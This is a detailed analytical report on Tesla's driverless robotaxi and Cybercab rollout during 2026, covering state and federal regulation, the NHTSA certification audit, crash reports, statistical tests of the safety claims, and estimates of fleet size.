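Charging and cleaning are more ordinary problems. A robotaxi can drive itself to a charger, but somebody has to plug in a Model Y, clean the cabin and retrieve lost phones. Tesla has an advantage because it already runs charging stations and service centres across the country, but it still needs local staff wherever it operates. Putting a few cars in many cities is therefore the cheapest way to make the service look widespread, but it is expensive to run, because ten cars in each of 30 cities require 30 teams, whereas 300 cars in one city can share a depot.

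Tesla expected to spend more than $25 billion on capital projects in 2026, so money did not seem to be the main obstacle. However, that total also covered robots, batteries and chip manufacturing.

### What five states required

Federal law sets standards for how companies build cars, while states set the rules for who may operate them on public roads. Those rules differ widely among the four states where Tesla had planned in 2025 to expand next, which Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) lists as California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida.

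| State | Requirements for paid rides with no human driver | What Tesla had by the end of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A state authorization, from 28 May 2026 | 42 registered cars |
| Florida | No state permit for driverless operation, but at least $1 million of insurance cover | No permit needed |
| Arizona | A written statement that the cars meet the legal conditions, a plan for dealing with police, and a ride-hailing permit | The ride-hailing permit, since November 2025 |
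| Nevada | Certification to the motor vehicle department and a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority | Approval for testing, since September 2025 |
| California | A deployment permit from the motor vehicle department and a driverless deployment permit from the Public Utilities Commission | A permit to test with a driver and a permit to carry passengers in cars with a human driver |

Florida was the easiest of the four new states for Tesla to enter, and by July it was the only state besides Texas where Tesla ran cars without monitors. Arizona was not much harder, because a company makes the required statement itself and Tesla already had the ride-hailing permit. Tesla's absence from Arizona in May therefore had more to do with its own readiness than with the state's rules.

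California is different because officials there review a company's evidence at each stage. A company first tests with a driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer the service to the public. Waymo got its permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco nearly five years later, in August 2023, though it did not spend all of that time waiting for officials. Tesla had not yet reached the driverless testing stage, so a driverless service in California by December was very unlikely, whatever version 15 could do.

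Musk's hope of a dozen states did not depend on California, though, because a company can start in the states with the lightest rules. Cities and airports can still slow it down, and some states were considering stricter laws. Asked in July about possible sensor requirements, Moravy called developments in New Jersey "a little bit disheartening". A law requiring lidar or radar would exclude Tesla's cars however well they drove. Moravy argued that states should set safety goals and let companies decide how to meet them.

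### Why federal law matters for the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their new cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell them without regulators' prior approval. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can investigate afterwards. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and do not require NHTSA to approve the software that drives the car.

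The Model Y has a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and Tesla certifies it like any other car. Removing the human safety monitor doesn't change that equipment, so federal equipment standards don't limit how many driverless Model Ys Tesla could run. NHTSA can still order a recall if it finds a safety defect, including one in the software.

A car that does not meet every federal safety standard needs an exemption from NHTSA, and the law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. The cars Musk was describing in Tel Aviv were all Model Ys, which meet the standards and so need no exemption. Particle.news cites USA Today as reporting that broader deployment would require Congress to raise the cap, but that is wrong for these cars.

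Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried to avoid needing an exemption by certifying its own vehicle without manual controls in 2022, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that the dispute lasted about two years before Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption. According to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026), Zoox received the exemption in July 2026 and could then start charging for rides.

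The cap of 2,500 exempt cars a year explains why Tesla chose the route that Zoox had abandoned. At that rate, Tesla would take 400 years to put a million Cybercabs on the road. Its Texas factory can make more than 125,000 a year, according to Su, so without the cap a million would take about eight years. The cap threatened Musk's long-term plan much more than his Tel Aviv forecast, because even 2,500 exempt cars in 2026 would have been more than 80 times the May fleet.

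NHTSA opened an audit on 3 September, the day Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the audit, estimates that it covers 1,000 vehicles. The audit mainly examines how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to a car without a human driver.

A week later, the agency sent Tesla an order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes several. NHTSA asked about the brake standard, which states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control"; the Cybercab has no pedal. It also asked about mirrors, about turn signals that switch off when the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them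 could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

Musk had given a different reason in July for fitting some Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals. The car has a new chassis, and Tesla needed test drivers to collect data on how it handles before putting many on the road.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the order, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla replied but marked the entire file confidential, so outsiders cannot assess its legal argument. No finding appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

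The rules may change before the dispute is settled. NHTSA has begun work on eight revisions, including to the standards for brake pedals and mirrors, but says the existing standards stay in force until it finishes. Moravy had told investors in July that Tesla needed nothing more from the federal government to increase Cybercab production. The audit cast doubt on that claim, although a friendly regulator that is already rewriting its rules may prefer to wait for the new ones to resolve the dispute. If NHTSA did rule against the Cybercab, Tesla could still expand with the Model Y.

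### The route through customers' cars

Musk's largest forecasts had always depended on letting existing owners use their cars without watching the road.

Older Teslas with Hardware 3 could not join the driverless deployment in 2026. Musk had ruled them out in April, and in July he said Tesla would probably upgrade them to a newer chip. He mentioned an improved version of the Hardware 4 computer and its successor, AI5, and expected both around the middle of 2027. According to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026), Tesla skipped a leading shareholder question about the upgrades on its October call.

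Hardware 4 was a better prospect. Musk said in April that it could support driving far safer than a human's, so cars did not immediately need AI5. Pierre Ferragu, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated on the same call that Tesla had sold about 100,000 cars in North America in the first quarter. Three years of sales at that pace come to 1.2 million. So if Musk was right about Hardware 4, close to a million Teslas already on American roads had the computers they needed to drive themselves.

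Tesla lacked software that it trusted to drive without supervision. In October it promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, Lambert reports, which removed any realistic chance of reaching hundreds of thousands of cars in 2026. Schock (2026), in *FSD 15 ist da*, notes that owners with version 15 still have to supervise it, although Musk says that the robotaxis run the same version. Robotaxis can operate without a driver partly because they stay inside an area that Tesla has checked and Tesla's staff can rescue them.

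That support also matters for privately owned Cybercabs. Musk said on 3 December that Tesla would sell "a few" that month, but that it had not finished the software an owner would need to rescue one that got stuck. Levin writes in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that they will work only in certain geofenced zones. Tesla therefore still has to check one area after another, even for privately owned cars.

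Private ownership of driverless cars also makes responsibility for crashes more complicated. Tesla tells owners of supervised cars that they are driving at all times. Tesla makes its own robotaxis, writes their software and operates the service, so an injured person has one obvious company to sue. With a privately owned driverless car, the owner might have neglected a worn tyre or a dirty camera, while Tesla would still be responsible for defects in the software.

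No single federal law settles how Tesla and a car's owner would share the cost of a crash. Florida treats an engaged automated system as the car's operator under its traffic laws, but that does not decide who pays for an injury. In the *Benavides* case, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame for an Autopilot crash and the driver the rest. A jury would have much less reason to blame an owner whom Tesla had allowed to sleep while the car drove. Releasing the software to a million customers would expose Tesla to claims over crashes in any of their cars, which gives it a financial reason to expand more slowly than the law allows.

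## How safe are the cars without a monitor?

Tesla's driverless cars probably injured fewer people per mile than human drivers do in cities, based on evidence up to 18 October 2026. That conclusion rests largely on Tesla's own count, and a federal crash report describes at least one possible injury that the count seems to leave out. The cars have driven far too few miles to show whether they are less likely than human drivers to kill someone.

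### The Austin crashes with a monitor aboard

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. Tesla had reported 14 such crashes in Austin by mid-February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). For most of a year, it withheld its description of every crash as confidential business information, while Waymo and other companies published theirs.

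Tesla later released the crash descriptions. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces all of them, covering July 2025 to March 2026. Every crash involved a Model Y in Austin with a safety monitor on board.

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped or creeping Tesla | 7 | 0–2 mph | One minor, with hospitalization |
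| A car reversed into a moving Tesla | 1 | 6 mph | None |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 mph | None |
| The Tesla, driving itself, hit a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a tow truck or a kerb (twice) | 6 | 1–18 mph | None |
| A remote employee drove the Tesla into something | 2 | 8–9 mph | One minor |

Other people caused about half of these crashes, as is usual for Waymo. The six crashes in which the car hit something while the software was driving happened at low speed. Four involved a thin or protruding object or a tight space, and in a fifth the car backed into a kerb while parking. In the sixth, a tyre had already burst on uneven pavement.

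The more serious injury was to a monitor, who reported pain after an SUV hit the Tesla from behind, and who later sought medical evaluation. Tesla did not add the hospitalization to its report until five months after the crash, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026), so the latest federal counts may still rise.

EVXL divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get its headline figure of about one crash every 57,000 miles. Human drivers average about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so by this comparison the robotaxis crash almost nine times as often. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the company reported to NHTSA that a pedicab had clipped a robotaxi's mirror at a red light, and few people would call the police about that.

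These 17 crashes are the ones that the Tesla employees monitoring the cars did not prevent, so the record is biased in Tesla's favour and cannot show how often the software would have crashed alone.

### Crashes with a remote employee driving

In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street in Austin and failed to move off. The monitor asked for help, and a remote employee took control, steered left over the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote employee drove a stopped car straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving probably limited the damage.

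A third crash happened in Houston in late spring. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that a remote employee was moving a Model Y that had stopped on a dead-end road, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla's report on the crash was the first in which it entered a remote operator as the driver. In two other reports, Tesla left that entry unmarked, so only the written description shows that a person was driving.

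The total had reached five by the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own before the employee took over. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but that difference is largely because Waymo gives its remote staff less control.

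Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, points out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. Takeovers that go well do not produce crash reports, and Tesla has not disclosed the total number of takeovers, so the share that end in a collision is unknown.

### From "zero incidents" to "zero notable incidents"

In April 2026 Elluswamy reported "zero incidents" in the unsupervised fleet and said federal filings reflected this, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). He was right about the filings, because all the crashes Tesla had reported by then involved cars with a monitor. The first driverless crash in the federal data dates from May.

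On 22 July Elluswamy made a more qualified claim to investors, that Tesla's cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He said other drivers had run into Tesla's stationary cars (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

That description fits the two crashes EVWire found in the filing for mid-June to mid-July. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then a Tesla waiting at a red light. In Dallas, the Tesla was parked. But the description does not fit the previous month's filing, which included the tree stump crash in Houston and one in Dallas where a car turning into a parking entrance hit a metal chain. A monitored robotaxi had hit a chain in much the same way in Austin in September 2025, so Tesla had apparently not fixed the problem. In August, TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets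 caught crashing through bollards* reported a collision with another narrow obstacle.

The newsletter Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. There were three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The newsletter concludes that crashes were increasing faster than mileage.

Tesla's mileage figures suggest that the cars were not getting worse, though the numbers are small. The fleet had driven about 380,000 miles by 22 July and drove roughly 1.6 million more in the next ten weeks. Mileage was therefore about four times as high in the later period, while crashes rose from nine to 15.

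The Cybercab's record is similar so far. NHTSA's data of 16 November list eight Cybercab crashes, four of them in driverless service in Austin. AutoPro's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) reports that those four happened below 5 mph and injured nobody. The other four cars had steering wheels and test drivers. Loynds writes that a 5 mph crash in Austin led to a hospital visit, but Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both injury crashes happened in high-speed tests with a driver. One of the test cars also crashed in Austin, which may explain the discrepancy.

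### Tesla's first robotaxi safety report

Tesla published its first safety report for the driverless service on 22 October, covering 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) driven between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item from DoNews, reports that Tesla used police data to estimate that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance. DoNews also lists California among the places covered, probably by mistake, because Tesla cannot run driverless rides there.

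A report that Tesla filed with NHTSA is hard to reconcile with the figure of zero injuries. In September, a Model Y carrying two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near roadworks in Dallas. One rider alleged that they sought medical care, and the report classes the crash as a minor injury with hospitalization, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. This is probably the one driverless injury crash that Motorhead found in the federal data up to September.

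If Tesla's benchmark for human drivers counts only injuries in police records, it would be consistent to leave out a rider who complained later. Tesla may also not count hitting a pothole as a collision. But a reader who sees "zero injuries" would not expect either exclusion.

### How much zero injuries can prove

A fleet with no injury crashes may be very safe, or it may have driven too few miles to have had one. If injury crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without an injury crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

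Tesla's estimate of nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles works out to about 2.9 per million miles for human drivers. The table applies both numbers to the driverless fleet at three dates, assuming the fleet had no injury crashes.

| Driverless miles | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Chance that human drivers would have had none |
|---|---|---|---|
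| 380,000 (July) | 7.9 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 2 million (end of September) | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.3% |
| 3.1 million (18 October) | 1.0 | 9 | 0.01% |

The July claim was therefore weak evidence of safety. Ordinary drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of covering the same distance without injuring anyone, and the data could not rule out an injury rate more than twice theirs. By October, luck was no longer a plausible explanation for the lack of injuries. Counting the Dallas pothole incident as an injury raises the upper limit on the rate from 1.0 to about 1.5 per million miles, which is still half the human rate.

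The evidence on airbags is weaker. Human drivers would have had about four deployments, and a fleet with the same average rate would have none about 2% of the time by chance.

The result depends heavily on which human rate is used. Americans nationwide suffer about 0.8 traffic injuries per million miles, below the limit of 1.0 for Tesla, so 3.1 million miles would not show that the robotaxis were safer than that average. A city rate is the right comparison, because the national figure includes long highway trips, on which crashes are rarer. Tesla's human rate of 2.9 is also lower than the one Waymo's data imply for its own cities, so Tesla does not seem to have inflated it.

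The calculation also assumes that the cars, software and driving conditions stay the same. Tesla changed the software and added cities during the period, and in the spring it still stopped the service in rain. The zero covers only the conditions in which Tesla chose to operate, which may leave out some of the hardest.

### Why ten million miles say almost nothing about deaths

Tesla told shareholders in December that the service had passed 10 million driverless miles. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, pairs that total with a count of zero incidents involving injuries, airbags or pedestrians, but that count covers only the period to 18 October. About seven million of the miles were driven after that date and are not yet included in the published injury record.

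Even ten million miles without a death would be weak evidence that the cars are safe. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.12 deaths in ten million miles and would have none about 89% of the time. Under the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper confidence limit on the cars' death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, or 25 times the national rate.

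Tesla would need to log about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Its fleet covered 558,000 miles in its best week up to mid-October, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). At that pace, that would take more than eight years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

If deaths were the measure, driverless Teslas would have to travel at least 2.5 billion miles to show the tenfold gain in safety that Musk predicted in Tel Aviv. A fleet that safe would probably have about three deaths over that distance, so proof would take even more miles. For years to come, any claim that driverless Teslas save lives will have to rely on data about injuries and airbag deployments, which are more common than deaths but only a rough guide to them.

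### Tesla's older comparisons for supervised cars

Tesla published safety comparisons long before it had robotaxis, and critics objected to its methods. In October 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot engaged, as Fortune (2026) noted. Tesla compared such figures with the average for all American driving.

One objection is that people use driver assistance mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and three in cities. Someone who drives half their miles on each will average two. Software that is just as safe as that person on both kinds of road, but drives only on highways, will average one and look twice as safe.

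Tesla also counted only crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure included milder crashes reported to the police. And Teslas are newer than the average American car, which is more than 12 years old and may lack automatic emergency braking. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the car rather than from who is steering.

Tesla published a more detailed safety report on FSD (Supervised) in November 2025, after a co-chief executive of Waymo had called for more data. Tesla said it counts a crash against FSD even if the driver took over or the system switched off shortly before impact. This addresses the suspicion that Tesla leaves out crashes in which the software switches off at the last moment. Tesla does not publish injury rates because it collects the data automatically from its cars, and it calls airbag deployments a "reliable proxy"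 for severity, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

Tesla now also gives a separate crash figure for driving off the highway. At the December shareholder meeting, it put the rate of major crashes with FSD at a ninth of the US average, but the rate off the highway at a sixth. The claimed advantage is smaller on the kind of road where robotaxis do most of their driving.

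Motorhead argues that the supervised record is getting worse. It counts 414 airbag crashes off highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. Tesla's customers also drove much further with FSD, and the share of those miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% between the November 2025 and October 2026 reports. A shift towards city streets would raise the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

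The robotaxi report avoids the biggest weakness of these comparisons, because no driver is there to correct the software's mistakes. The difference in vehicle age remains, and a new Model Y protects its passengers better than an old car does, regardless of the driver.

### Waymo's matched comparisons

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts every crash regardless of fault. In an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal injury.

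Waymo also publishes the crash rates behind these percentages, with 95% confidence intervals. In a later version of its results, it reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, again a reduction of 82%. If that count covers the 271 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of June, the rates are about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and about 0.7 for Waymo.

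A fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would average about two such crashes in 3.1 million miles, and would have none about 12% of the time. Tesla's record is therefore consistent with its cars being as safe as Waymo's, somewhat safer, or somewhat less safe. Tesla would need several times the mileage to show which is true.

Waymo also analyses its own record and has critics too. Researchers at Hunter College in New York, whose work Walford describes, found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 1.5 times that of New York City's for-hire drivers. In the San Francisco Bay Area it was more than three times as high. Professional drivers are a sensible standard for a taxi service. Unlike Waymo's analysis, though, this comparison doesn't match driving by place, which matters because a mile in slow Manhattan traffic carries different risks from a mile on a wide road in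 Phoenix.

DSHR's Blog (2026), which criticizes both companies' numbers, cites a finding that taxi and livery drivers crash a third less often than other drivers. If the same were true of injury crashes in Waymo's cities, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73% when compared with those professional drivers.

The transport researcher David Zipper wrote in February that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His caution is reasonable for crashes overall, since people often do not report minor ones. But Waymo's evidence on injuries is much stronger than he suggests, and much stronger than Tesla's.

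### Grey kittens on grey tarmac

On 2 October 2026 Musk said the main problem Tesla was trying to solve was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night. Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, quotes him as writing, "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." The headline is blunter than Musk was but fair, because he was describing a problem Tesla had not yet solved.

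A camera needs light and contrast to distinguish an animal from the road, while lidar can detect a small shape whatever its colour. Waymo's newest cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Musk argues that extra sensors make a car less safe because their readings can conflict with those from the cameras, and the software then has to choose between them.

Tesla's safety report gives three figures as zero, and all three would stay at zero if a robotaxi killed a cat. Federal reports can include collisions with animals, and one describes a monitored Tesla that hit a dog in September 2025. The car slowed and swerved, but its bumper pushed the dog into the path of a van. The dog then ran off. The collision happened at a junction with a green light ahead, and Tesla does not blame poor visibility in its account.

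The problem also matters for people, though less directly. A standing adult is much larger than a kitten and easier to see, but someone lying in the road in dark clothes, or a fallen piece of cargo, could be nearly as hard for a camera to make out.

When Musk spoke, Tesla had just moved closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m. By 19 November it was offering rides around the clock in all its cities, Loynds reported. The safety figures to 18 October therefore come almost entirely from a service that closed at night, so they give little indication of how the cars drive after midnight.

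## What did Tesla deploy between May and December 2026?

Between 18 May and 3 December 2026, Tesla's driverless service expanded from three cities in Texas to eight in Texas and Florida. The fleet grew from about 30 cars to more than 1,000, mostly after the Cybercab entered service in September. By December, Tesla had reported more than 10 million driverless miles but had not opened the service in a third state.

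The table lists the main steps. Its car counts are not directly comparable, because some are of cars people saw on the road and others are of cars Tesla registered or announced.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Cars | Driverless miles to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Musk spoke in Tel Aviv; cars without monitors ran in Austin, Dallas and Houston | About 30 | No figure |
| Early June | Those cars began serving the whole Austin area | About 20 active | No figure |
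| July | Service opened in Miami, Orlando and Tampa | No figure | 380,000 by 22 July |
| 3 September | First paying Cybercab passengers in Austin | More than 200 on Robotaxi Tracker | More than 1 million |
| Late September | Texas registrations rose sharply | 476 registered in Texas | Nearly 2 million by 30 September |
| October | Cybercab fleet grew in Austin | About 300 Cybercabs in Austin by 10 October | 3.1 million by 18 October |
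| November | Service opened in Fort Worth and San Antonio | No figure | No figure |
| 2–3 December | Austin area grew again; shareholders met | More than 1,000 | More than 10 million |

### Florida in July

In June, Tesla let its driverless cars serve the whole Austin area, which covered about 245 square miles. Even if all 20 active cars had been in Austin, there would have been one car for about every 12 square miles.

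Tesla next expanded to Florida. Rides without a monitor began in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to that month's report to shareholders, the *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The Florida service was driverless from its launch, unlike Austin's. Tesla did not say how many cars it had deployed in any of the three cities.

All three were among the seven cities Tesla had planned to open by the end of June, so it opened them only a few weeks late. The report still marked two of the other cities, Phoenix and Las Vegas, as "Preparations Underway". Tesla described such preparations as testing, permits and training for emergency crews.

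The report also counted seven metropolitan areas with a live robotaxi service. An employee still sat at the wheel in one of them, the San Francisco Bay Area, so only six were driverless.

Tesla's customers had travelled 2.5 million paid miles up to then, of which 380,000, or about 15%, were without an employee monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla often limited the service to outlying areas, according to the same article. Someone in one of the new cities might therefore have been unable to take a driverless Tesla downtown.

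### The Cybercab in Austin and Dallas

Tesla began making the Cybercab in Texas in the second quarter. Engineers tested production cars on public roads, and in July employees started taking rides around the factory campus.

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September. Musk sent out dozens of the gold two-seaters that day and posted "A Storm of Cybercabs" on X, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026), an Associated Press story. Tesla's shares rose more than 5%.

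The story raised the question of whether people would want to ride in a car they couldn't take control of in an emergency. In a Pew survey from February, seven in ten American adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car, while 23% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable. That is tens of millions of people, far more than Tesla's fleet could carry, so public reluctance was unlikely to limit the service in 2026.

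Some of the early rides went badly. One passenger's 10-minute trip turned into a 70-minute detour, Electrek reported.

Tesla had registered 67 Cybercabs in Texas by 22 September and had about 300 in Austin by 10 October. On the 21 October earnings call, Musk announced that Dallas would be next (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*). By early December, Cybercabs were carrying passengers in both cities.

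Tesla's factory can make more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, or about 31,000 a quarter. According to Su's figures, Tesla made only about 7,000 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter, including Cybertrucks, so Cybercab output was less than 25% of capacity. Tesla told shareholders in July that a shortage of battery packs was the main limit on its vehicle production in the near term, which may explain part of the gap.

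### Two hundred active cars or eight?

The Associated Press reported on 3 September that Tesla had more than 200 robotaxis without safety drivers. Less than three weeks later, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that the active fleet in Austin was about as small as on the service's first day in June 2025.

Both figures came from Robotaxi Tracker. The higher one covers all six cities in Texas and Florida. The Associated Press did not say what period it covers, but it is too large to be a one-week count by volunteers, so it is probably a running total or a 30-day count. Lambert's figure covers only cars that people saw carrying riders in Austin in the seven days to 22 September.

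His article contains other numbers that help to connect the two:

| Cars counted on 22 September | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered in Texas | 476 (409 Model Ys and 67 Cybercabs) |
| Registered cars that volunteers had ever spotted | 265 |
| Registered cars that volunteers had spotted in the past 30 days | 179 |
| Cars seen carrying riders in Austin in the past seven days | 8 |

Lambert argued that a registration is only an entry in a database, and that Tesla's supporters were wrong to treat the growing list as proof of a growing service. He was right, since Tesla had added 285 of the 476 cars in the previous 30 days, and many may not yet have carried anyone. But he compared registrations for all of Texas with the eight active cars in one city.

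Even if the figures are accurate, they don't support his conclusion that Tesla had "no net growth" in 15 months, because every car in June 2025 had a monitor and the cars in September 2026 did not.

The tracker had counted more than 100 active cars in Austin in early September, up from between 20 and 40 for most of the year. Lambert attributed the increase to Tesla's launch event. Tesla had invited supporters and people with large social media followings, who posted videos of their rides for a few days and then left.

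That explanation undermines his own conclusion. If the people photographing the cars left Austin, the tracker would have shown a sharp fall even if every car had kept running. In May, volunteers had found nearly all of Tesla's roughly 40 registered cars, but by late September they had found only 56% of a much longer list. Some of the missing cars were probably not yet in service, and others were probably carrying riders who did not report them.

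### What the mileage shows about the fleet

Tesla's mileage figures provide a check on the counts. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the company announced its first million driverless miles at the Cybercab event, up from 380,000 in late July. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, called the six-week increase "sharp". By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million.

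The fleet drove roughly a million miles in the 27 days after the launch, or about 37,000 a day. Even if each car drove 300 miles a day, which would take 15 hours at an average of 20 mph, Tesla would have needed more than 120 cars on the road each day.

If only eight of them were in Austin, Tesla must have had well over 100 in Dallas, Houston and the three Florida cities. That is hard to believe, because Dallas and Houston had about three active cars each in May and every Cybercab in service was in Austin. The launch week can't account for most of the miles either, because a hundred extra cars driving 300 miles a day for a week would have added 210,000 miles.

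The count of eight was therefore almost certainly far below the number of cars running. The figure of more than 200 was much closer.

The next table estimates the fleet's size over time by assuming that each Tesla drove 150 miles a day, a more typical distance. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June with around 3,500 cars, or nearly 160 miles per car per day. The figure for early July relies on Su's report that total driverless mileage grew about eightfold in the third quarter, which implies a total of around 235,000 miles at the end of June.

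| Period | Driverless miles | Miles per day | Cars needed at 150 miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June to 22 July | About 145,000 | 6,600 | 45 |
| 22 July to 3 September | 620,000 | 14,000 | 95 |
| 3 to 30 September | About 1 million | 37,000 | 250 |
| 30 September to 18 October | 1.1 million | 61,000 | 400 |
| 18 October to 2 December | 6.9 million | 153,000 | 1,000 |

Each row is consistent with other reports from the time. An analyst on the July call thought the fleet numbered in the dozens, the tracker showed more than 200 cars in September, and Tesla said it had more than 1,000 in December. Daily mileage increased about tenfold between the second row and the last, or roughly 20% a week. In July Musk had put weekly growth at more than 10%.

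Tesla supplied all the mileage figures, and no outsider has checked them. They may include miles the cars drove empty on the way to a rider or a charger, whereas the tracker counted cars with passengers. A large fleet with few customers would produce high mileage and few sightings, so the mileage shows that many cars were driving but not how many people they carried.

The 10 million miles were probably all driverless, since Tesla describes them that way on its safety page, according to 新浪汽车. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, pointed out that Tesla's announcement on X did not specify whether the total included supervised trips or testing. If it included the 2.1 million paid miles that Tesla had driven with an employee aboard by July, the driverless total would be below 8 million, and the last row of the table would fall to about 700 cars.

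### A bigger Austin and two more Texas cities

In November Tesla opened in Fort Worth and San Antonio, and by December it was in eight cities. Tesla counted metropolitan areas in its July report, and by that measure it was in seven, because Fort Worth is in the same metropolitan area as Dallas.

At the start of December, Tesla also expanded its Austin service area by 56%, to 689 square miles, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队里程破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), a short Chinese news item. The expansion included the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park and made the area almost three times as large as in June.

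In spring Tesla had about one car for every five square miles of Austin, including cars with monitors. With only the 300 Cybercabs it had in October and no Model Ys, it would have had one for every 2.3 square miles in December. That would cut the distance a car has to drive to reach a rider by about a third. The improvement is probably greater, since the fleet kept growing after October. But waiting times also depend on how many people want a ride, and no systematic test of them like the one Reuters ran in April appears to have been published since.

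### Version 15 and customers' cars

Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to customers in North America on 21 November. The date comes from 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese guide to the shareholder meeting. Tesla advertised greater safety and a new display called Tesla Reality View, which shows the driver how the driving software interprets the car's surroundings and what the car is about to do.

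Such a display may help a driver notice that the software has missed something, but it has no such use in a robotaxi, where nobody on board can correct the mistake.

Owners still have to supervise version 15, so its release did not add any driverless cars. It did reach many people, as Tesla had 1.74 million FSD customers at the end of September, two thirds more than a year earlier. More than three quarters of its new cars in North America came with a subscription. Owners of older Hardware 3 cars received only a reduced form of version 14, which Tesla had begun sending to them in the United States in the second quarter.

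Musk had wanted version 15 before deploying a very large fleet. Tesla did most of its expansion before customers received that version, but its robotaxis had early builds of it by July, so the expansion doesn't show that he abandoned the condition. A fleet of 1,000 may also be smaller than what he meant by "very large".

### The shareholder meeting of 3 December

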